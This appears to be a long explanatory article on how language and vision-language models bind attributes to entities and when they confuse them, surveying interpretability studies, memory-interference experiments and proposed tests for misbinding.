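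Researchers could test for this in a language model by asking about every person in the prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs Ann with Paris and Bob with Rome. If the model answers Rome for Ann and Paris for Bob, it has swapped their cities. If it answers Rome for both, it has copied Bob's city to Ann and may have lost hers. Such a duplicate would count as a guess under Tabi and colleagues' analysis, even though a retrieval error could produce it, so a version for language models would need a separate category for duplicates.

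### Signs of misbinding

Four findings would together make a strong case that a model has misbound facts in its prompt:

- Its wrong answers name competitors' attributes more often than guessing predicts. The baseline must reflect how the model actually guesses, which researchers can estimate by asking about a person the prompt mentions without giving a city.
- Its errors increase with the number and similarity of the competitors. Number is weak evidence by itself, because guesses hit competitors more often too. With 16 people and 25 cities, 15 of the 24 wrong answers, or 63%, belong to someone else. Similarity is more informative. Renaming Bob "Anna" leaves the cities unchanged, so a guessing model should not start giving Ann his city more often.
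- It knows each part separately. It can list the people and the cities, and can say where Ann lives when the question is easier. This makes missing knowledge an unlikely cause.
- It answers correctly when it handles one person at a time. Deleting the others also shortens the prompt, however, which may help for unrelated reasons. A fairer comparison would replace their sentences with equally long text that names no cities.

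A model that guesses only from the cities in its prompt could produce the first pattern, but it should not choose the city of the person whose name most resembles Ann's more often than the other cities. Tabi and colleagues describe a similar pattern that the psychologist Michael Pratte reported in people. When people were confident in a wrong-item answer, it tended to come from the item most like the target on the cued feature. Their unconfident wrong-item answers were spread evenly across the other items, as guesses would be.

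### Why learned facts are harder to test

When a model answers from memory, the prompt doesn't list the people it could have confused. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for a politician, that birthplace could belong to a colleague, a namesake, a relative or any of the thousands of other people it learned about in training. A researcher who looks for a match after seeing the answer will usually find one, even if the model was guessing. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 50 chance of having been born in the guessed city. With 100 candidates, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With five candidates chosen in advance, it is about 10%.

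The baseline is also harder to set. An even spread over 25 cities is a reasonable baseline when an experimenter has drawn the cities at random, but real birthplaces are far from evenly spread. For an American politician, Chicago is both a likely guess and the true birthplace of many people whose birthplace the model could have misattributed to that politician.

Isolating one person is also difficult. An experimenter can delete Bob from a prompt but cannot easily delete Joe Biden from a model's weights, so asking only about Barack Obama doesn't isolate him from everything the model learned about other people.

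### A proposed test for learned facts

The design proposed here has not been run. It adapts a control used by McMaster and colleagues, who replaced one competitor's value in the data with a random value that participants had never seen, and measured how close responses came to it by chance. For learned facts, the equivalent is a decoy person whose birthplace is just as plausible but who has no particular connection with the target.

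1. Choose several thousand people whose birthplaces the model gives correctly under at least one wording of the question. This screens out most missing knowledge, so the result will apply only to errors on facts that the model can sometimes retrieve.
2. Before collecting any errors, list five possible sources for each target, such as people with similar names or people whom texts often mention alongside the target. The model must reliably know their birthplaces, which must differ from the target's. Leave out relatives, because a sister's birthplace is a sensible guess.
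3. Measure what the model would guess. Describe an invented person with the target's nationality, profession and decade of birth, and record how likely the model is to name each city.
4. Pair each source with a decoy whose birthplace is a different city but an equally likely guess by that measure.
5. Ask for the targets' birthplaces in many wordings, and count how many wrong answers match a source and how many match a decoy.

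If the model is only guessing, its errors should match sources and decoys about equally often. Suppose that out of 400 errors, 100 match a source and 30 match a decoy. The difference is 70, so about 17.5% of the errors came from the listed sources rather than from guessing. The true share of misbindings could be higher, because the lists will miss some sources. The decoys also have to be as plausible as the sources, since any difference in plausibility would look like misbinding.

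A second experiment could test the cause more directly by training a model on invented people. The experimenter would assign each person one of 25 cities at random and give some of them a partner with a similar name, such as Marta Kellin and Martha Kellen. If the model guessed evenly among the cities, a wrong answer for Marta would match Martha's city only 1 time in 24, or about 4%. Invented facts learned in a short period of extra training may be easier to confuse than facts repeated thousands of times in training, so the error rate itself would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

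The experimenter would then train a second copy of the model in the same way, changing only the partners' cities. If Martha's city changes from Oslo to Lima and the model's wrong answers about Marta tend to change from Oslo to Lima too, Martha's record is the source of the error. Guesses based on Marta's name or the general popularity of cities should not change this way.

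## How do language models tie attributes to entities in a text they are reading?

Since 2023, researchers have worked out in some detail how language models keep track of which city is Ann's and which is Bob's when a prompt states both. Researchers can also deliberately make a model confuse the two.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short prompts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of the two lived in. They proposed that the model marks each entity and its attribute with a shared tag, called a binding ID, so that Alice and France get one tag and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country whose tag matches his.

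On this account, each tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

vector at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b_E(0)

vector at "France" = f(France) + b_A(0)

vector at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b_E(1)

vector at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b_A(1)

Here f stands for the meaning of the word and b for the tag, with E for entities and A for attributes. The two halves of a tag can be different vectors, provided the model can match them. The f terms are the same however the names and countries are paired, so without the tags they are equivalent to the feature code from the fruit example. The tags add the missing information about which name goes with which country.

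Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this account on a version of Meta's LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. The one they called factorizability is that everything the model needs about an attribute is in the vectors at that word. They replaced the vectors at "France" with those for the first country in a different prompt, while holding the later vectors fixed. When asked about Alice, the model then named the new country's capital, and it still answered correctly about Bob. When they replaced the vectors at both "Alice" and "France", the model answered correctly about the new name, but when asked about Alice it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers.

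The other prediction is position independence, meaning that once the vectors carry their tags, their places in the text should not matter. Transformers encode each token's place separately, so Feng and Steinhardt could gradually move the two names' vectors past each other until they had traded places. The model's answers hardly changed, though they should have reversed if it paired each name with the nearest country. Moving a country later in the text did make the model somewhat more likely to choose it, whoever it belonged to.

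#### Making a model swap two people's countries

In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags. They averaged the vectors for first-listed countries and, separately, those for second-listed countries over 500 samples. Differences between individual countries average out, so the difference between the two averages is approximately b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the vectors at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand" exchanges the two countries' tags. The same method works for the names.

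| Change to the vectors | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

The scoring compared only the answers that fitted the two countries in the prompt, so an accuracy near zero means the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairings, as the account predicts. Random vectors had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone did not cause the errors.

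This misbinding is an illusory conjunction in the strict sense, because the model still represents both people and both countries, and only the pairing has changed. The experiment shows that a language model can fail this way, although here the experimenter caused the failure.

In a further experiment, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a smaller LLaMA model with others of their choosing. When the two new tags were far apart, the model usually answered correctly. When they were close together, its accuracy fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing between two people. This suggests that anything that brings two tags closer together could make a model confuse the entities they belong to.

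Tags from one kind of prompt can work in another. In a prompt with three people, where chance accuracy is 33%, tags taken from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the same kind of prompt. Tags from short biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but in one question-answering task a model used a different method.

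### Order as a tag

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, investigated what distinguishes one tag from another. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction tracked the order in which the boxes appeared. This information is carried by a small region of the model's vector space, which they called the order subspace.

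Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction. After one step, the model's output placed the stone in Box Z, and after two steps, the map. Three steps gave the map again, but four gave the fifth object on the list, skipping the coat in fourth place. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

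In this arrangement, the third box's tag is close to the fourth's and far from the seventh's. Models have trouble telling close tags apart, so we would expect them to confuse adjacent items.

An order tag is compatible with position independence because the two findings concern different stages. Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors that the model had already tagged, and the tags moved with them. Order can determine which tag a word receives even if the word's exact place no longer matters afterwards. Dai and colleagues also distinguish order from place in the text. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of a prompt shifts every later word, but Box Z is still the first box.

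### How a model retrieves the answer

A tag is useful only if the model can find its match. Attention does this by comparing two vectors. The position that needs information produces a query, and each earlier position produces a key. In simplified form, the share of attention that goes to an earlier position s is

attention to s = exp(query · key_s) / Σ exp(query · key_j)

where the sum runs over all the available positions. The dot product is large when query and key point in similar directions. If both contain the same tag, most of the attention goes to the right word, and its content flows into the answer.

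In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills his with beer and Carla fills hers with coffee. The model gives each character, container and drink an order tag. It copies the tags of the character and container to the drink they belong with, where they serve as an address. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model copies their tags to the end of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer to the matching address. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

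The model answers the question with two lookbacks. The first retrieves the drink's order tag, here "second", and the other uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee".

A patching experiment confirmed the intermediate step. The answer to the original story was coffee, the second drink. A second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the answer was tea, the first drink. The experimenters copied the vector at the end of the second prompt into the original run. When they copied it at about layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was not the answer to either story. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so the vector at these layers must have carried the drink's place in the order rather than the drink itself.

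Prakash and colleagues suggest why training would produce such a system. A model processes text from left to right, so it processes a passage before any question that follows it. It cannot prepare every possible answer, but it can store addresses that make many different answers easy to retrieve.

This arrangement can fail in two ways. If the address beside the coffee is wrong, the model has stored the wrong pairing. If the pointer is wrong, the stored pairing is intact but the model retrieves a different one. The same question, whether storage or retrieval failed, came up with swap errors in human memory.

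#### Testing the match between queries and keys

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, directly altered the tags inside queries and keys. They told the model that a rabbit, a sock and a toy were in three boxes, instructed it to swap the contents of two boxes, and asked about one of the boxes. They focused on attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own queries and keys. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for the model to answer correctly 89% of the time.

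Researchers shifted the query from one box's tag towards another's in the attention heads that pointed to the answer. In 47% of cases, the word that received the most attention changed from one with the first tag to one with the second. Shifting the keys instead caused this change in 31% of cases. Shifting both, so that query and key matched again, caused it in 12%, not far above the 6% for a random shift.

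The effects were much weaker in another model, Gemma 3 12B. In two Llama models, the keys carried most of the tag information, and shifting queries and keys together did not cancel the effect. Models therefore seem to share a general strategy of retrieval by tag but implement it differently.

An attention head may also have too few dimensions to keep several tags separate. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained single attention heads to find an item by two independent features. Heads with enough dimensions kept the features separate, while those with too few compressed them into shared dimensions, where they interacted. This resembles the superposition catastrophe on a small scale. But most of the heads still reached 99% accuracy, so shared dimensions do not necessarily cause errors. Lee and colleagues leave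 open how often real models compress features like this.

### Three mechanisms

Much of the evidence for order tags came from prompts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups, where each group is a set of items that belong together, such as a person and a food. They found that order alone could not explain how models retrieved items from longer lists, and identified three mechanisms that work together:

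- The positional mechanism finds the answer by the place of its group in the list, such as "the food in the fourth group".
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, as in "the food that goes with Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer's own word, such as a pointer to "tea".

The reflexive mechanism matters more for a question like "Who loves tea?" than for "What does Tim love?", where it looks redundant. Attention can only read earlier positions, and "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot encode that he loves tea. The model instead copies a pointer to "Tim" into the vector at "tea". When asked about tea, it follows that pointer back to the name.

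#### Separating the mechanisms

Normally all three lead to the same word, so the output does not reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made them disagree by patching a vector from one prompt into another:

| | Original prompt | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
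| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They took the vector at the end of the source prompt, just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it at the same point in the original run. The source question was about Ann, who was in the second group and loved pie. If the vector carries a position, the model should retrieve the answer from the second group of the original prompt and output "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the model should locate Ann in the original prompt and output "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the output should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the output should still be "tea".

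The patch might have produced "pie" by carrying over the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the original prompt. Carrying over the answer would have made the model output "cod". Patching the same layer as before did not do this, but patching the next layer did. The earlier layer's vector must therefore have held a pointer, which had no "cod" to point to in the original prompt.

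#### Where position becomes unreliable

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. They used two kinds of prompt with all nine models and ten kinds with two of them, and the results were similar throughout. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers when the patch pointed to the middle.

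In the middle of the list, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. The reflexive mechanism was the stronger of the two when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last.

Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to, becoming rarer with distance. If the patch pointed to the tenth group, for instance, the model often named an item from the ninth or eleventh. The internal vectors also represented position imprecisely. Probes could easily tell the first and last groups apart from the others, but the middle groups overlapped, especially in longer lists.

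Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the three mechanisms into one formula, which gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R identify the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that varies along the list. Each bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore favours i_P and the groups near it, while the other two mechanisms each favour a single group.

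The formula's predicted probabilities scored about 0.95 for similarity to those of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 1 means identical. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. These scores measure how well each formula predicts the model's behaviour after patching, including its mistakes, not how often the model answers correctly.

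The 20% figure describes cases in which the experimenters made the mechanisms disagree, so it is not an accuracy rate either. When they made position agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently gave the answer the two shared.

An unaltered model could still make an error if its position information is blurred and no other mechanism identifies the right group. In an invented example, position gives the tenth group a score of 3 and its two neighbours 2.7 each, and the name in the question adds 4 to the tenth group's score. When these scores are converted into probabilities in the usual way, ignoring the rest of the list, the tenth group gets about 97%. If the name adds nothing, the tenth group gets only 40%, and the model will probably name a neighbour's item.

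Long stretches of text between the groups seem to weaken this safeguard. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact", small amounts made little difference to Gemma 2 2B. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models tend to miss information halfway through a long text.

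### When the facts change

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that described seven boxes and then objects being added, removed or moved. Tang and colleagues used probes at the end of the prompt to test whether CodeLlama 13B keeps a running record of what each box contains, as a person might. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes correctly identified whether each was in the box in question nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%), but which box each was in less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%).

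The model seems to gather information about a box once the question names it, instead of updating all the boxes as it reads. Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion about swaps. The models they studied kept the original pairings and redirected the search when asked about one box, which led them to the object originally stored with the other.

Tang and colleagues also erased the signal marking that a newly added object was in its box. About 80% of the resulting errors named an object one position away from the correct one, whereas random picks from the other objects would have done so at most about a third of the time. Roughly another 10% listed objects in the order of the text, and the rest had no obvious pattern. The result supports the idea of a blurred position signal, and it comes from a different intervention than the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used.

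#### An error that needs no patching

When a prompt says to remove the pill from Box 0, the models attach a "removed" tag to the pill and not to the combination of pill and box. This works if there is only one pill, so Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would make errors when two boxes each contained one. After an instruction to remove the pill from Box 0, an unaltered CodeLlama 13B wrongly omitted the other pill from Box 3 in 56% of cases, and an unaltered Llama 3.1 70B did so in 27%. Erasing the tag restored the pill in nearly three quarters of those failures.

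This is a binding failure because the model has recorded that a pill was removed but not which one. However, the result is an omitted fact rather than the false statement that a typical misbinding produces.

Other prompts gave more mixed results. When the text said to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, the smaller model left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and the larger one in 49%. This instruction is confusing, and a person might also assume it was a mistake and remove the hat from Box 3. When an object was removed and then put in another box, the smaller model failed to list it in 62% of cases, but the larger one in only 1%. CodeLlama 13B is also weak at the task in general, listing a box's full contents correctly only about 19% of the time in prompts with a single added object.

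### How similar is this to human binding?

The closest parallel is between order in a text and location in vision. Feature integration theory says people bind features that share a location, and language models bind an entity to its attribute partly because the two share a place in the order. Both people and models tend to confuse neighbours. The patched models named items from adjacent groups, much as people shown Prinzmetal's circle of letters named adjacent letters. Of the three explanations for human errors, imprecise location fits these results best.

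In vision, the imprecision increases with distance from where a person is looking, but in language models it is greatest in the middle of a list, and the first and last items are clear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this to human memory, which also favours the beginning and end of a series.

Models can also manage without precise positions, unlike the patient R.M., who often joined features wrongly after he lost the ability to locate objects. A model that no longer encodes whether Ann was ninth or tenth can still find her city through her name. This should protect it from many position errors, but the lexical mechanism may confuse similar names, such as Anna and Anne, as the interference explanation predicts.

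Another difference is that models learn their binding mechanism in training. The transformer design doesn't require order tags, and the variation between the Gemma and Llama models suggests that training can produce more than one mechanism. Findings from these open models may therefore not apply to the strongest current models, whose internal vectors outside researchers generally can't edit.

A transformer also keeps the vectors for every word in its prompt, and attention can retrieve information from them when the question arrives, whereas people in Treisman's experiments could not look again after missing a pairing. When a model gives the wrong city for Ann, it is more likely to have retrieved information from the wrong part of the prompt than to have lost the sentence about her.

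Asking the model for Ann's job as well as her city would help show whether an error came from a pointer or a tag. The model should also give Bob's job if a blurred pointer led it to Bob's group, but it should still give Ann's job if only the city had the wrong tag. The neighbour errors Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed look more like blurred pointers than wrong tags, so they are probably not illusory conjunctions in the strict sense.

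## Do models mix up attributes more often when there is more to keep apart?

People join the wrong features more often when a display contains more objects. Language models might also mix up attributes more often under higher load, which is the number of entities, attributes or competing values they must keep apart at once. One reason to expect this is that their order tags become harder to tell apart in the middle of long lists. Researchers have tested the effect of load with long texts and with crowded images. The image tests are closer to the human experiments, because most of the text tests vary how many values one item has had over time, not how many items could exchange values.

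### Old and new values of one item

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: hammer". The stream covered 46 category names, or keys, and each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn. Updates to different keys were mixed at random. At the end, the models had to give the latest value of every key.

Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates:

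accuracy ≈ a − b × ln N

Here N is the number of values per key, and a and b differ between models. Going from 10 values to 20 lowers accuracy by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. Mid-sized models began with perfect accuracy, but all except one fell to 0% at 400 values per key. The largest models still did fairly well at 400.

Most wrong answers were values that the same key had held earlier. These errors are misbindings in the broad sense, since the value is real but belongs to the key under another relation ("earlier value of" instead of "current value of"). They are not illusory conjunctions, because no second entity is involved. They are more like giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace than like giving Biden's birthplace as Obama's.

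The longer streams also made the prompt longer, which could have caused the decline by itself. Wang and Sun therefore ran a version with a constant prompt length, always using 46 keys with the same number of values each and varying only how many keys the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two keys but was right less than 5% of the time when reporting all 46. Prompt length cannot explain this drop. But the number of old values per key was also constant, so the control shows that reporting more keys is harder without testing whether more old values would also lower accuracy at a fixed length.

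Longer values also reduced accuracy. When each value consisted of ten words run together, every model scored below 40%. This is harder to interpret as interference, because copying a long string exactly is difficult even without competing values.

Wang and Sun also tried telling the models to forget a key's earlier values. This barely helped, and the wrong answers then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. They had much more success when they put a fake exchange in the middle of the prompt, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. The model apparently treated the earlier updates as part of a finished task.

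#### Results for larger models

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on the same kind of stream, including leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. With 3 values per key, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, in which new information disrupts old more than the reverse.

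The leading models differed widely. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all loads in a score with a maximum of about 188. For the latest value, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 and GPT-5 scored 99, although GPT-5 scored slightly higher for the first value. A large drop under this kind of load is therefore not inevitable.

They also classified about 15,000 errors, from these models and 15 others that had completed only part of the test:

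| Type of error | When asked for the first value | When asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| A value of another key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value absent from the prompt | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near miss | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The models were not guessing from general knowledge of each category, because their wrong answers almost never named a value outside the key's history. The categories contained between 478 and 624 possible values, so even with 300 values per key, a random wrong guess from the smallest category would fall outside that history more than a third of the time. The models could still have been guessing among the values they had just read. Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that invented values became common at the highest loads, so the two studies conflict on what happens when performance collapses.

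The two studies' results also differ on which old values models return by mistake. Wang and Sun found that, when there were few updates, wrong answers tended to be values from just before the latest one, as we would expect if models tracked position only roughly. Chattaraj and Raj asked the same question with three values per key and found that wrong answers were mostly the first value.

The 0.7% figure for values of another key may understate how often models confuse entities, because in both studies every value came from its key's own category. A swap would therefore produce an answer like "visual art: hammer", which a model can reject on meaning alone. In a prompt about several people who each live in a city, every city is a suitable answer for every person, so the rate of swaps could be much higher.

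### Two items in competition

The two-key task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* comes closer to a swap between entities. The prompt assigns a word such as "apple" to KEY1 and, after some filler, another such as "banana" to KEY2. After more filler, the model must give the value of KEY1. The experimenters drew the values from about 50 words and tested models with two to three billion weights.

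They separated errors in which the model named a wrong candidate from those in which it produced something else, such as punctuation. Wrong candidates made up 65% to 100% of errors in the base models and 60% in a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to follow instructions. The 100% is based on about four errors in 800 trials, because it came from Gemma 2 2B, which was right 99.5% of the time.

The published results don't show how many of the wrong candidates were "banana", the other key's value, rather than one of the other words. "Banana" was probably the most common error, because the filler in these trials also repeated it 12 times. When the filler repeated a single neutral token instead, Qwen2.5-3B was right at most 3% of the time, but the share of its errors that named a wrong candidate fell from 43% with 128 tokens of filler in each stretch to none with 1,024. The headline figure therefore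 depends a lot on the repetition of "banana", which a reader could easily miss.

Repetition alone did not produce these errors either. When the filler repeated the rival word but the prompt never assigned it to a key, less than 1% of Qwen's errors named a wrong candidate at filler lengths of 256 tokens or more. The combination of a second key and a repeated value seems to have mattered, which supports misbinding. However, KEY2 was also the most recent assignment before the question, so the model may have copied the value from the last line that looked like the question without comparing the two keys.

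In Qwen's wrong-candidate errors, the last-layer probe recovered the correct value 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler and 39% with 512. A probe halfway through the network recovered it only 8% and 3% of the time, respectively. Patching experiments on three models suggested that late attention layers tended to bring in the right value and that late MLPs then tended to favour the wrong one. That would mean the models made the error when selecting a value, not by losing the original pairing.

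With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows the model could do the task, but the restatements also brought the answer closer to the question and repeated the right word several times. The experimenters designed controls with irrelevant and false restatements but reported results only for true ones. In a more natural task based on notes, with 2,048 tokens of filler, true restatements raised Gemma 2 9B from 82% to 100% but Llama 3.1 8B only from 43% to 60%.

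### Several facts about one person

The experimenters in the two-key task varied the distance between items, not their number. A closer test of load comes from Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), who copied the design of Anderson's fan effect experiment in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They gave two models, Mistral and SOLAR, 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", in which each person and place appeared up to three times. The models then had to complete a statement about one person and one place with "present" or "absent". Models have no direct equivalent of human response time, so the researchers measured the probability of the right word.

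When a pair was not on the list, both models gave a lower probability to "absent" if the person appeared in more sentences. More sentences about the place had the same effect in Mistral but the opposite effect in SOLAR. When the pair was on the list, neither number had a significant effect, whereas Anderson's participants slowed down for true sentences too. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can look up a listed pair, leaving little uncertainty.

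The result resembles human memory conjunction errors, but it is weak evidence that such errors would appear in a model's answers. In a related experiment with lists of birds and other categories, four of the six models showed no significant effect. Roberts and colleagues are unsure whether the effect is large enough to make models recall facts wrongly.

### Similar names in long prompts

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that passages about people or things with nearly the same name as the target did not clearly reduce accuracy in any model, although interference between similar codes should make such names especially likely to cause errors. The test also included prompts of similar length that contained unrelated text or passages in the same format as the target's. The only clear effect was in a Claude model, whose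 accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when the distracting passages shared the target's format. GPT-4.1 had a 3-point drop that could have been chance.

These results don't rule out an effect of similar names, since the estimates were imprecise. Many requests to Claude also failed for technical reasons (about 35% at around 20,000 tokens), and the analysis had to exclude them. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that similar names are a major source of error for every strong model.

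Individual swaps do happen. *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in a system that compresses long documents into vectors before answering questions. The documents said that William Johnson was born in 1856 and Wilson Johnson in 1860. When asked who was born earlier, the system stated that Wilson was born in 1856. The developers think that compression blurred the link between names and dates. This is a good candidate for an illusory conjunction, because the system had retrieved both men's details. But it may instead have retrieved William's record by mistake, and a single example can't show how common such errors are.

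### Crowded images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so they can take much the same tests as Treisman's participants. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave several of these tests to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also tested some image generators.

#### Search and counting

In the search task, the models had to decide whether an image contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target had a unique colour, such as a green circle among red circles, every model was always right, however many objects there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone therefore cannot explain the models' difficulty with combinations. Similarly, people take longer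 to find a combination when there are more objects, but their search time for a unique colour barely changes.

Campbell and colleagues scored only whether the answer was right, so they counted false reports and misses together. A model that reports a green L in an image without one may have joined the green of a T to the shape of a red L, but a model can miss a green L without joining anything wrongly.

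The models also had to count between 1 and 20 objects. They did well up to about five and much worse from six onwards, close to the limit for people who have no time to count one by one. They were most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with overlapping codes. Swapping the colours of two identical red squares would change nothing, so errors in counting identical objects cannot be illusory conjunctions. They are more likely failures to separate the objects, which Greff and colleagues treat as a different part of the binding problem.

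#### Describing a scene

Campbell and colleagues tested for wrong combinations most directly by asking the models to list the colour and shape of every object in a scene. Flat scenes had 10 to 15 objects, and three-dimensional scenes had 8 to 12. The researchers varied the number of "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet. A model that combines these features wrongly may report a yellow X.

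Descriptions contained more errors when scenes had more triplets, in both flat and three-dimensional scenes. Errors also increased with the number of objects. Image generators showed the same pattern when drawing scenes from descriptions. Feature overlap therefore seems to matter in addition to the number of objects, as we would expect if interference causes the errors.

However, the scoring counted the edits needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, so it did not distinguish a wrong combination, such as a yellow X, from an omitted triangle or a colour that was nowhere in the image. Treisman and Schmidt's comparison between conjunction errors and feature errors would have separated them and remains the obvious way to analyse these descriptions.

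*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It consists of 9,366 pairs of images in which the target swaps its colour, shape or both with another object. Both images in a pair contain the same number of objects of each colour and each shape, so a feature code cannot distinguish them.

### Why shared codes limit capacity

Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to how models represent objects. A system that must represent 10 colours and 10 shapes could use a separate unit for every combination, which would take 100 units, or one unit for each colour and each shape, which would take 20. Adding 10 sizes would raise these totals to 1,000 and 30.

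The smaller code is called compositional because it builds each object from reusable parts. It also helps a system generalise, because what the system learns about red in one shape applies to red in any other. The system can then recognise a red triangle after seeing only red squares and blue triangles. A system with a separate unit for red triangles would have to learn about them from scratch.

But the compositional code is ambiguous when several objects are present, as in the fruit example. The more widely a system shares its parts across objects, the fewer objects it can represent at once without confusion, unless it has some other way to bind the parts together. Campbell and colleagues conclude that binding errors are evidence that a model has learned reusable features, since a separate code for every combination would not produce them.

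Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) later looked for these shared codes inside Qwen2.5-VL in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They showed the model single letters in different colours and measured how similar its internal vectors were. If the model uses shared codes, its vector for a red L should be more similar to its vector for a red T than to its vector for a green T. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with this prediction, and at 0.63 with the prediction for separate codes. In crowded scenes, the model's attention also went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

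Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, linked this overlap to errors. They estimated a vector for each coloured shape from images that contained only that object. They then asked three models whether scenes with 2 to 40 shapes contained a target combination of colour and shape. For each scene, they found the object whose vector was most similar to the target's. This similarity corresponds to the overlap s in the earlier memory example.

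The models made more errors when the overlap was greater. The correlation between overlap and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. When the target was absent, the models falsely reported combinations such as a purple heart in a scene with a purple star and a blue heart. These errors are the closest parallel in models to the false reports of a plus sign in Prinzmetal's experiment.

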